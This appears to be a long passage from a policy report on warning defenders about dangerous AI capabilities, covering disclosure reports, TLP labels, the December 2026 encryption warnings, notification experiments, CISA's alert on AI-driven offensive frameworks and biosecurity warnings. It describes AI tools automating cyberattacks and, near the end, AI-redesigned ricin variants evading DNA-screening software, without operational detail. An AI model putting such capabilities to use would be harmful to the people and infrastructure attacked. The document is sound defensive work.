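The confidential report has to contain enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test and decide how fast to act. It should identify the exact version of the model, ideally with a hash of the weight files so that the recipient can confirm they have the same copy. It should state the number of attempts and successes, the tools used and any further training. It should also list the money, hardware and skill needed to use the capability, because one that takes a specialist and $50,000 to bring out calls for a different response from one that takes a single prompt. On known misuse, the finder should describe where they looked, since "none known" could mean that nobody checked. The report also needs a named contact and a list of everyone else who has received it.

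The finder should state confidence as a number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed to the phrase, but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A finder can avoid this ambiguity by writing, for example, "we think there is a 90% chance that another competent team would get the same result". The finder should give a separate figure for the chance that criminals could use the capability.

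The notice to defenders can leave out most of this. A water company's network staff need to know which equipment to protect, what to do, by what date, and whom to call if they see something odd. They also need a reason to believe the notice, as the complaints about the secretive DNS patch in 2008 showed. Stating that a government evaluator has reproduced the result gives them a reason without revealing the method.

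The public notice should cover how serious the danger is, whom it affects, what they should do and what the finder is withholding. The last item is easy to forget, but readers notice gaps and guess at what fills them. For the earlier example of a retrained model that could attack water companies' controllers, the notice might read:

> An openly available AI model can be adapted to attack the Model 7 controller, which many water companies use. We know of no attacks so far. If you run one of these controllers, disconnect it from the internet by Friday 12 March. Households do not need to do anything. We are withholding the name of the model and the method until at least 9 April, to give companies time. We will update this notice by 19 March.

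### Marking how far a message may travel

Security teams use the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely recipients may share a sensitive message. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol and published the current version in 2022.

| Label | Who may see the message | Use in the water example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it from the sender | How to retrain the model |
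| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The rest of the confidential report |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Early notice to a security company that protects several water companies |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Notice to all water companies |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Public notice |

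The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely than it allows has to ask first. Before choosing, the finder should consider who will have to act on the warning. Under AMBER, a security company can warn the water companies that are its clients. But a water company that receives the same message may not be free to show it to the contractor that runs its network, because the contractor is not its client. The finder can solve this by adding a line that permits sharing with such contractors.

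The labels are a convention with no legal force, so they don't override a court order or a public-records request. They also work less well as the number of recipients grows. A finder who sends a GREEN notice to a thousand water companies should expect a journalist to have it within days, and should leave out anything that would be dangerous if published.

It is also worth telling recipients whether they may admit that they have had a briefing, since even that can start people looking.

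### Who should sign, and when

The evaluator that reproduced the result and an agency whose advice defenders already follow should sign a joint notice. It helps if the developer is willing to sign too, because a public dispute over the facts would give defenders an excuse to wait, but the other two should not delay the notice to get its signature. Each extra signatory adds a round of approvals, so one body should keep the master text and have authority to release it at once if the news leaks.

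Some organisations will want to publish their own statements anyway. They should at least describe the severity in the same sentence, word for word, and publish at the same hour. That hour should be early on a working day, when defenders are at their desks and the signatories can answer questions.

Defenders should normally get their notice first, with only as much time before publication as they will use.

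### The encryption warnings of December 2026

American agencies and AI companies issued a confusing series of warnings about encryption between 30 November and 5 December 2026. The warnings were based on discoveries from AI models that the companies had not released, so the episode is useful for studying how to run a warning but doesn't show what happens when the model is open.

Most secure connections on the internet rely on two older kinds of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, although nobody has built one. NIST has therefore been publishing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, since 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

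On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several outside cryptographers a set of papers on lattices, including a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Rumours started before the papers came out. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes a speculative article in *Nature* on 26 November and a cryptic post linking to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The site listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. The cryptographers had formed the group to give calm advice, but people took its existence as a sign of disaster.

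Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and the cryptographers published their assessment the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far from practical. The new result mainly shows that security would grow more slowly than experts had believed if designers enlarged each building block of the lattice. Both standards keep the blocks at a fixed size and add more of them to increase security. CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they could support.

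On Wednesday 2 December the NSA issued its call to upgrade, along with the milder statement it signed with CISA and the White House cyber office. It addressed the call to the owners of national security systems, which *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes as the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. The NSA (2026) cited discoveries by AI companies affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

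Eight technology companies then backed the government's advice: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (ABC News, *'Do not ignore this'*, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that the company had been briefed, that it was a "big deal" and that he could not give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes his advice to readers about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". In another post, which he later deleted, Prince suggested that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a very widely used form of RSA.

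*AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies, which depend on this kind of mathematics, lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since 4 September, almost three months before the warnings, so the warnings can't explain the whole fall.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the NSA had been referring to weaknesses the two companies had found. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

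| Statement | How serious | What it affects | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG, 30 November | Nowhere near a practical attack | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Keep moving to the new standards |
| NSA, 2 December | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing | Some systems in current use, unnamed | Speed up immediately |
| NSA, CISA and White House cyber office, 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" | The same, unnamed | Upgrade quickly |
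| Cloudflare's chief executive, 2 December | A "big deal" | Assume RSA and elliptic curves | Move urgently |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Some internet cryptography, unnamed; not the new standards | Follow the NSA's steps |

### Two findings that looked like one

The NSA published its notice two days after the lattice papers came out and did not say whether the notice was about them. Otto (2026) linked the two in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Matishak and Martin were more cautious, pointing out that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and had not changed its advice on the lattice standards.

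Confusing the findings mattered because they had opposite implications. The lattice papers slightly reduced confidence in the new standards, while the secret weaknesses were a reason to abandon the old ones sooner. Someone who thought there was only one finding could reasonably conclude that the government was rushing everyone onto encryption that AI had just undermined.

One sentence on 2 December saying that the notice did not concern the lattice papers would have prevented this. Attackers would have learned very little from it, since the NSA had already revealed that the problem was in systems people were using.

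NIST, which sets the civilian standards, could also have cleared up the confusion. Late the next day, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The statement was useful to anyone worried about the lattice papers, but it did not explain the other finding. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) added that NIST had not linked to the statement from its home page or news pages.

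### Two levels of alarm

The NSA's notice and the three-agency statement can both be right. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, so the danger depends on how long the messages must stay secret. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test. Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. The information is at risk if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*.

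Suppose replacement takes four years and a practical attack is ten years away. A diplomatic message that must stay secret for 25 years is already at risk, because 25 + 4 is more than 10, but a shopper's payment details that matter for only one year are safe, because 1 + 4 is less than 10. The NSA was writing for people with long-term secrets, while most of the public has short-term ones.

The agencies should have explained that difference in one notice. Britain's NCSC came closer to doing so. According to Otto, its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised a "measured approach" for most users.

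The American public instead had to reconcile two official statements with the posts of an executive who had seen the evidence. Zack Korman, who runs a security start-up, told Sabin that handling a natural disaster this way would be "chaos". The US National Weather Service has a better system, issuing a "watch" when a dangerous storm is possible and a "warning" when one is happening or about to happen. A similar pair of terms would suit AI capabilities, with the lower one for capabilities that nobody is known to have misused.

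### What to withhold

Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they also did not disclose whether the findings broke the encryption completely or only weakened some mathematical assumptions. Without these details, people assumed the worst. Futurism's headline for Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond anything the NSA had announced.

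The agencies had a good reason not to name the algorithms, because doing so would have shown hostile governments, some of which have excellent mathematicians and their own AI, where to look. Their mistake was to leave the omission unexplained for three days. In the notice of 2 December, they could have listed what they were withholding, why, and when they would next decide whether to release it. Even the statement of 5 December gave no date for naming the algorithms.

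A safer way to reassure people is to name something that is not affected, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the post-quantum standards. But a long list of exclusions reveals what is affected. If there were five main kinds of encryption in use and a notice said four were unaffected, readers would know the fifth had the problem.

Companies' actions can also look like clues to the secret findings. Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop accepting certain keys based on an elliptic curve called P-256, which some companies use to vouch for websites. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that Google gave no explanation. The decision may have been unrelated to the findings, but it came amid rumours about elliptic curves. Signatories should tell each other about related announcements in advance, then either explain or reschedule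 them.

The same care applies to open weights. A curious reader may be able to work out a withheld model name in minutes if the notice includes advice to block traffic from one particular hosting service.

### What the agencies and companies got right

Both sets of findings went privately to people who could check them or act on them. The cryptographers had two weeks with the lattice papers, which let them publish an independent assessment on the same day as Anthropic, so journalists didn't have to rely on the company's word alone. The next day, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), which gave separate advice to people who already used the new standards and people who were only planning to. Most defenders would find advice in this format more useful than a press release.

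The NSA also told its readers to list where their systems use encryption, assess the risk, plan replacements for old equipment, and make sure that new equipment could switch algorithms later. An existing rule required new national security purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, so at least some readers had a deadline.

Nobody doing this work needed to know which algorithm was weak, because the replacement was the same regardless. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore did much less harm than secrecy usually does. Defenders against an open-weight model often lack such a ready-made replacement, so the finder may have to give them more detail.

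By the first weekend of December, it was too early to tell whether the warnings had made organisations move faster. Market prices are a poor measure of that, because a warning can frighten investors and still succeed in getting hospitals and banks to replace weak encryption. A clearer warning might have achieved this without frightening investors.

### Why HAWK was easier

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery much more openly. On 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, it published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

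The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. A public notice should explain a figure like this in terms of what an attacker could do, because a reader could easily assume that "half as strong" means twice as easy to break.

Anthropic named HAWK as the affected scheme, described the attack and gave its cost. Experts could check all of it, which left no room for rumours. But HAWK was not in use anywhere, so attackers could not use the details to break anything. Its small group of designers could also deal with the problem by withdrawing a proposal. The encryption behind the December warnings, by contrast, protects much of the internet and takes years to replace.

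A finder should decide how much to publish based on how many people are exposed and how quickly they can protect themselves. A finding about released weights usually resembles the December case in both respects. HAWK is a better guide when only a few developers need to act and they have not yet published their next model.

### Correcting, updating and closing a warning

Each warning should have a version number, a date and one permanent web address. An update should begin with what has changed and whether readers need to do anything differently. The finder should promise a date for the next update and keep to it even if there is no news, because people often take silence as bad news.

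Some events should trigger an update straight away:

- someone uses the capability in an attack;
- a second team fails to reproduce the result, or finds a much cheaper way to get it;
- part of the withheld information leaks;
- a new protection becomes available;
- the developer releases a model that changes the advice.

A correction should go to everyone who received the original warning, through the same channels and with the same prominence. If the finding was wrong, the sender should admit it in the first line and list which precautions people can reverse. A water company that disconnected its controllers may be paying staff to drive out and operate them by hand, so each day of delay costs money.

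Lowering a warning's stated severity matters as much as raising it. In October 2026, early warnings about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, set off fears that much of the internet would go offline. The flaws proved much harder to exploit than the warnings had suggested. Sabin worries that after several such scares, fewer people will believe the next warning, even if it is accurate. A finder who openly downgrades a warning may be embarrassed, but defenders will have more reason to trust the next one.

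When the finder relaxes secrecy, each document needs a new TLP label so that recipients know whether they can discuss the confidential report after a public notice appears. If only part of the report has become public, the rest should keep its old label.

A finder can close a warning about open weights for one of three reasons: the finding was wrong, a newer warning has replaced it, or the recommended protections have become routine. The closing notice should give the reason, since "closed" could mean either that everyone is safe or that nobody is still working on the problem. It should also include any details the finder no longer needs to withhold. Some details, such as a method for making a pathogen, may have to stay secret permanently, and the notice should state this so that nobody waits for them to be published.

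## Warning cyber defenders and checking that they act

A cyber agency that receives a warning still has to get it to the people who can install the patch, disconnect the device or block the attack, and they may never have dealt with the agency. In several experiments, researchers tried to tell people about a weakness in their own systems, and most of those people did nothing.

### Whom to reach after the first agency

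Warnings should usually go first to the maintainers of widely used software, because a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. In the earlier example of a model that attacks water companies' controllers, the manufacturer might fix the flaw with one update, while each water company could only work around it.

Cloud and security companies can protect customers who never read the warning. In March 2014 a Google employee discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt connections. The flaw let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, heard about it privately and patched its systems a week before the public announcement. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reports that Red Hat, which distributes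 a version of Linux, had less than a day's notice, and that Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Durumeric and colleagues think this poor coordination delayed repairs.

Sector information-sharing centres pass news of threats between organisations in one industry, such as hospitals or banks. They can turn a warning about an AI model into a warning about the equipment their members own. But membership is generally voluntary, and the smallest organisations are the least likely to join.

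Operators with few staff are the hardest to reach. A small town's water company may have one person who looks after its computers part-time and rarely reads security bulletins. Contacting the contractor who services its equipment may work better than emailing the company. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contact details for many affected parties as a growing problem for researchers.

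### What direct warnings achieved after Heartbleed

The 100 most popular websites were all safe from Heartbleed within 48 hours of the announcement. But three weeks later, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet and found almost 590,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They excluded devices that the owners probably could not patch, then looked up the address that each remaining network listed for reporting abuse. They randomly split the resulting contacts, about 4,600 in all, into two groups. On 28 April they emailed the first group a list of each contact's vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide, and they sent the second group the same email nine days later.

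After one day, 20.6% of the contacts in the group emailed first had patched at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of those not yet emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the emails had raised the share by almost half. Once the second group had been emailed too, both groups levelled off at about 57%. Most contacts never replied, but many of them patched anyway, so a sender can't tell from the replies whether a warning worked.

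All seventeen operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and tried to fix it. They most often explained that they did not control the machines that were still vulnerable or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the useful part of the email was the list of machines.

Operators also tended to stop after installing the patch. Because Heartbleed could leak a website's secret key, a vulnerable site needed both the patch and a new security certificate with a new key. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after 48 hours replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A warning should therefore list every step, including the ones that seem obvious to an expert.

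### Direct messages and intermediaries

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested who should deliver a warning. One of their experiments concerned industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, like the controllers in the water example. They emailed some operators directly. For others, they gave the list of exposed systems to national cyber-response teams, or asked US-CERT, the American team, to pass it on. A control group heard nothing until the study ended.

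Two days later, 6.8% of the operators who had received a detailed direct email had fixed at least one system, compared with 1.7% when the warning went through national teams and 1.0% when it went through US-CERT. After two weeks, operators who had received the detailed email were three times as likely as the control group to have acted. No method in any of the study's experiments got more than 18% of contacts to act.

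Operators in the US-CERT group did no better than those who received no warning, and Li and colleagues suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the lists. CISA has since taken over US-CERT's work and may treat an urgent report very differently from a university's list of exposed machines. A finder should still ask CISA whether and when it contacted the operators.

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) reported somewhat better results with intermediaries. The researchers found 43,865 websites running WordPress, a popular publishing program, that had flaws for which patches already existed. They also found 925 sites with flaws of their own that the owners did not know about. They divided the sites into five equal groups. For one group they wrote to general addresses such as "info@", for another to the registered owner, for a third to the hosting company, and for a fourth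 to trusted third parties such as national response teams. The fifth group received nothing.

| Experiment | Time since first message | Repaired after a warning | Repaired without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (contacts that patched at least one machine) | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| WordPress flaws with patches (websites) | About a month | 25.1% to 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Flaws unknown to the owner (websites) | About a month | 8.6% to 16.8% | 2.2% |

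The warnings made little difference to the WordPress sites, because many owners were updating their software anyway. They made a much larger proportional difference to the sites with unknown flaws, where the trusted third parties did best. About half of the reports opened through this route came from a single vetted community of security professionals. Ten of the national teams that replied opened no reports, and neither did the five largest hosting companies. An intermediary can evidently help a great deal if it knows and trusts the sender.

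Most warnings failed because nobody read them. Recipients opened the reports for only 5.8% of the sites, but owners fixed about 40% of the flaws in the reports that were opened. Multiplying the two gives about 2.3%, which is close to the extra repairs on the WordPress sites. A better explanation of the flaw could at most raise the 40% to 100%, which would mean two and a half times as many repairs. A channel that people read could increase repairs by much more.

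The evidence on detail and reminders is less consistent. Li and colleagues got their best results from emails that contained the full explanation, though the advantage over short emails was not statistically significant. Stock and colleagues later sent full details to the WordPress owners in their control group, who fixed fewer sites than owners who had received a link, possibly because spam filters caught the longer emails. Reminders got more people to open the reports in Stock's study, but second emails had no effect in Li's. A sender whose first email gets no response should probably follow up within days by phone or through someone the operator knows.

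### When a warning names no single flaw

All these researchers could tell an operator which machine was vulnerable and how to fix it. Someone who warns that an open model is good at breaking into small networks can't do either, so operators will probably respond less than they did in the experiments.

An agency can narrow that gap by turning the general warning into specific instructions for each operator. If a model is good at attacking remote-access software, the agency can scan for old versions and tell each owner which machines to update. Britain's NCSC could send these messages through its alert service, and CISA has long offered free scans of organisations' internet-facing systems. A finder can help by stating which kinds of system the model attacks most reliably.

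Each notice should also ask for something the recipient can finish quickly, such as disconnecting two specific devices by Friday. In Li's study, most of the extra repairs came within a few days of the email, so a notice that asks for a year-long security programme may produce very little.

### CISA's alert of 30 November 2026

The most prominent recent warning of this general kind is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks, such as Artex, Cairn and PentAGI, use a language model to carry out stages of a cyberattack automatically. CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

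CISA asks organisations to take ten actions "immediately". Five reduce exposure: taking systems off the internet, installing patches, strengthening logins, limiting what each account can do, and dividing networks into separate parts. Two improve detection, for example by watching for sudden bursts of activity. The other three prepare staff to respond, for example by naming people who can take "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an attack.

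This is good advice, but a water company with one part-time technician can't do ten things immediately, and CISA does not rank them. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI promoted its own six-step plan, Countershift, the next day. A small operator would have been better off with one short list from both agencies. Disconnecting unnecessary systems is a sensible first item because it takes little time and protects against many kinds of attack.

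CISA also did not say how many incidents there were, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert did not name the models behind the tools either. A hospital can manage without the names, but companies that host models could use them to look for abuse, and evaluators could use them to help decide which open models to test next.

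CISA's main claim is that these tools let attackers work faster and hit more organisations, but do not change their techniques or "the vulnerabilities they target". Britain's NCSC evidently agrees, since it titled its alert *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The claim is mostly reassuring, because it means existing defences still work. But Greig also cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. Defenders can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, so dividing up the network and detecting intruders become more important.

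Attackers can also get past staff who monitor a network just by moving quickly. Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. If a company's staff watch its network only from nine to five on weekdays, a three-hour attack that starts at a random time in the week has about a two-in-three chance of finishing before anyone is at work to see it. Such a company needs software or an outside firm that can cut off a suspicious account at night without waiting for permission. CISA's item about preapproved containment covers this, but it is second to last on the list and should be higher.

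### The October surge

Defenders were already overstretched when the alert came out. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security release covered 975 vulnerabilities in September 2026 and 1,415 in October, up from an average of about 100 before June. Besides the PHP flaws, Black October brought serious flaws in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code.

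A count of disclosures exaggerates the extra work, because one Microsoft update can repair many flaws at once. It also combines flaws of very different urgency. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* argues that a serious flaw may not be urgent for every organisation, and that calling everything an emergency does not help defenders decide what to do first. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), much faster than the 80-day median that VulnCheck reported for the first half of the year. The two companies may be counting different things, or attackers may have sped up. Either way, defenders need to know quickly which few flaws attackers are using.

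Companies that help victims recover from attacks ran short of staff. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, reached full capacity on 29 October after simultaneous calls from clients in Asia, the United States and Europe, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Greig cites firms that saw 30% to 100% more breaches over about a month than a year earlier. Those figures may be somewhat high, because a victim who contacts three firms before finding one with room could be counted by all three. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, found that some security companies were not struggling. Still, an operator whose emergency plan is to call an expert should sign a contract with one in advance.

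Sabin (2026) reported in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that responders were dealing with false alarms as well as attacks and new flaws. Anyone who warned them about a model then should also have told them what could wait.

It is unclear how much open models contributed to the surge, and nobody has published a breakdown. Closed models probably account for more of the disclosures. The number of Microsoft flaws seems to have started rising around June, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and the organisations with early access to Mythos had been finding thousands of vulnerabilities since the spring. But other people were using open models by then too.

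Even less is known about the attacks. Lambert wrote in early October that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that even an open Mythos would have been more or less fine. By 30 October he still largely held this view but was "nervous", and he conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive period of adjustment. He also noted that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone using GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

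Investigators could help settle whether open models are to blame for Black October by publishing which models they find in the settings of captured attack software. Without that evidence, it is too early to say.

### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic chose which organisations received Mythos early, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In a proposal published by Aspen Digital, four employees of the telecommunications company Comcast argue that AI companies should not make such choices alone. No AI company knows all the software that phone networks, power stations and banks depend on, so a private selection can leave whole industries out. It can also give some companies an advantage over competitors.

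The Comcast employees want public rules on who qualifies, what participants must do, who goes first, who coordinates the work and who sets the rules. Comcast would presumably like early access itself, but the argument about gaps is sound, because a water company, for example, is unlikely to know the right person at Anthropic.

Open models leave much less time for early access. Z.ai planned to hold GLM-5.3's weights back for two weeks, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 days before its deadline for publishing the weights. Developers could use such a delay to give a few dozen maintainers free access and help. Maintainers can find some flaws in 11 days but often need longer to repair them, so a developer that expects its model to be good at hacking should start giving access earlier.

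Once the weights are public, defenders can run the model on their own computers, so a hospital can examine its systems without sending details of them to an AI company. But many defenders lack money and expertise. The Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each to produce. If a similar search cost the same for other software, a government or charity could fund tests of 500 important programs for about $500,000. Repairing the flaws would cost extra, and maintainers who already have hundreds of unrepaired flaws would need money for repairs more than another search.

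How defenders run the model also matters. In the Anthropic experiment that Johnson described, the agents that coordinated used about a third as many tokens per flaw as the agents that worked separately. In XBOW's tests, letting a model interact with running software was more important than showing it the source code. A maintainer should therefore give the model a test copy of the program to attack, on a machine with no connection to real users.

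### Moonshot's change to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also respond by making its next model less dangerous. Moonshot filtered both the text and the later practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, it announced this on 24 October, about a week after China proposed its export controls and in the middle of Black October. Either event, or the July tests of Kimi K3, could have influenced Moonshot, so the change does not prove that warnings work.

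If the scores on Moonshot's own hacking test are the share of tasks completed, the filtering doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. This would inconvenience attackers, but they could retry failed tasks or retrain the model on hacking data.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to defenders, because it becomes worse at finding flaws in their own software. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention. Filtering still seems sensible for a company that can't withdraw its weights, particularly since defenders can use other models to check their code. Independent evaluators should repeat the test, preferably after trying to train the missing skills back in.

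### Measuring whether a warning worked

The sender should decide before the warning goes out how to measure its effect. Three measures cover most of what matters:

- **Time to acknowledgement:** how long it takes until a person at each organisation confirms receipt. An automatic reply does not count.
- **Share of exposed systems repaired:** how many of the systems that were at risk are now safe, according to a scan or inspection.
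- **Groups never reached:** which kinds of organisation have not responded through any channel.

An overall average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 1,000 water companies have 4,000 exposed controllers between them, and the results two weeks after the warning look like this:

| | 200 large companies | 800 small companies | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that acknowledged within two days | 180 (90%) | 240 (30%) | 420 (42%) |
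| Exposed controllers | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Controllers disconnected | 2,700 (90%) | 200 (20%) | 2,900 (72.5%) |
| Companies never reached | 4 (2%) | 400 (50%) | 404 (40%) |

The agency could truthfully announce that almost three-quarters of the controllers were safe, even though half of the small companies had never heard from it. In the third week, the agency should phone the 404 missing companies rather than email everyone again. It should start with those that serve the most people, and ask equipment suppliers and local officials to help.

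Some of the 2,900 repairs would have happened without the warning, as the control groups in the experiments show. An agency can't ethically withhold an urgent warning from half of the companies to measure this. But if its staff can only phone 100 companies a day, they can call them in random order. Comparing the companies already called with those still waiting would show how much the calls achieved, without delaying the work.

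If warnings fail, someone may have to cut off the exposed system. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied quarantine, which isolates a vulnerable system until its owner repairs it, in *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019). They thought it could work better than notices alone, which had produced disappointing results. An internet provider could quarantine a neglected home device with little risk. But cutting off a water company's controller could stop its staff from running the pumps, so someone must speak to the operator first.

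## Warning biological defenders

A water company can disconnect a controller within days, but no health authority can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. Biological defenders therefore need warning much earlier than cyber defenders do, and the warning has to leave out anything that could be used as instructions for making a pathogen.

### Why biology needs a different route

Biological defenders have very few past cases to compare a warning with, whereas cyber agencies can draw on the attacks that computer networks face every day. Twist Bioscience, a large company that makes DNA to order, has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, thinks the number of people really attempting misuse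 "may be very close to zero". The low number of referrals is reassuring, but it leaves out any suspicious orders that Twist didn't notice.

Biological details also stay dangerous for longer than software exploits. An exploit loses most of its value once people install the patch, while a method for making a pathogen keeps working until people have immunity or a treatment. Better equipment can make old information more useful. Scientists worked out the genetic sequence of poliovirus in 1981, and in 2002 a team in New York State built the virus from sequence data and purchased DNA, without starting from live virus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026).

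Countermeasures take a long time to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's sequence to emergency authorisation. That was extraordinarily fast, and the developers knew which virus they were targeting. A warning that a model can help design viruses may not name a specific virus to defend against. Checking the model can also take weeks or months, according to Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) in *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

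They also point out that biology has no settled procedure for handling a danger found in a model. The International Health Regulations require governments to report outbreaks, but that duty does not cover findings about a model. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, adds that the US government and AI companies have no established channel for sharing information about biological threats. A company may be legally safer saying nothing, because passing on certain weapons-related findings can bring civil or criminal penalties under export-control law.

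Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, proposes a centre where companies and intelligence agencies could share secret information, starting with biology. The centre would suit a large American developer, but only US citizens could get the necessary security clearance, and a university team in another country may well be the one to find a dangerous capability in open weights.

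### Who can act on a warning

| Defender | What a warning lets it do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis companies | Check certain orders and customers more closely | Which kinds of order to look at |
| Makers of screening software | Build and test a repair | Examples that the software misses, sent securely |
| Public-health laboratories | Check that their tests would detect an altered pathogen | Which family of pathogens is affected |
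| Biosecurity agencies | Test the claim and plan the response | The full report, sent securely |
| Vaccine developers | Choose which families of virus to work on first | Which family is affected, and how strong the evidence is |

Only the agencies and the software makers need material that might help an attacker. A short notice is enough for the others, and leaving that material out makes it safer to tell more of them. Benjamin Trump and colleagues warn against sharing only with a few companies and national partners, because the relevant expertise is spread across hospitals, universities and laboratories, including those in regions likely to suffer most from an outbreak.

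Two organisations can help a finder reach the DNA synthesis industry. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has more than 40 members in 10 countries. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, wants to help AI developers tell the right people about a discovery before publishing it. Both took part in the best-documented biological warning so far.

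### The toxins that DNA screening missed

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. DNA companies use software to check orders for genes that would produce dangerous proteins. Horvitz and Wittmann wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it.

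Such tools can suggest new sequences of building blocks that should fold into the same shape as a given protein. The two men designed thousands of versions of ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and asked Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. The versions passed undetected, according to a podcast by Microsoft Research. They worked only on computers, and nobody made the proteins.

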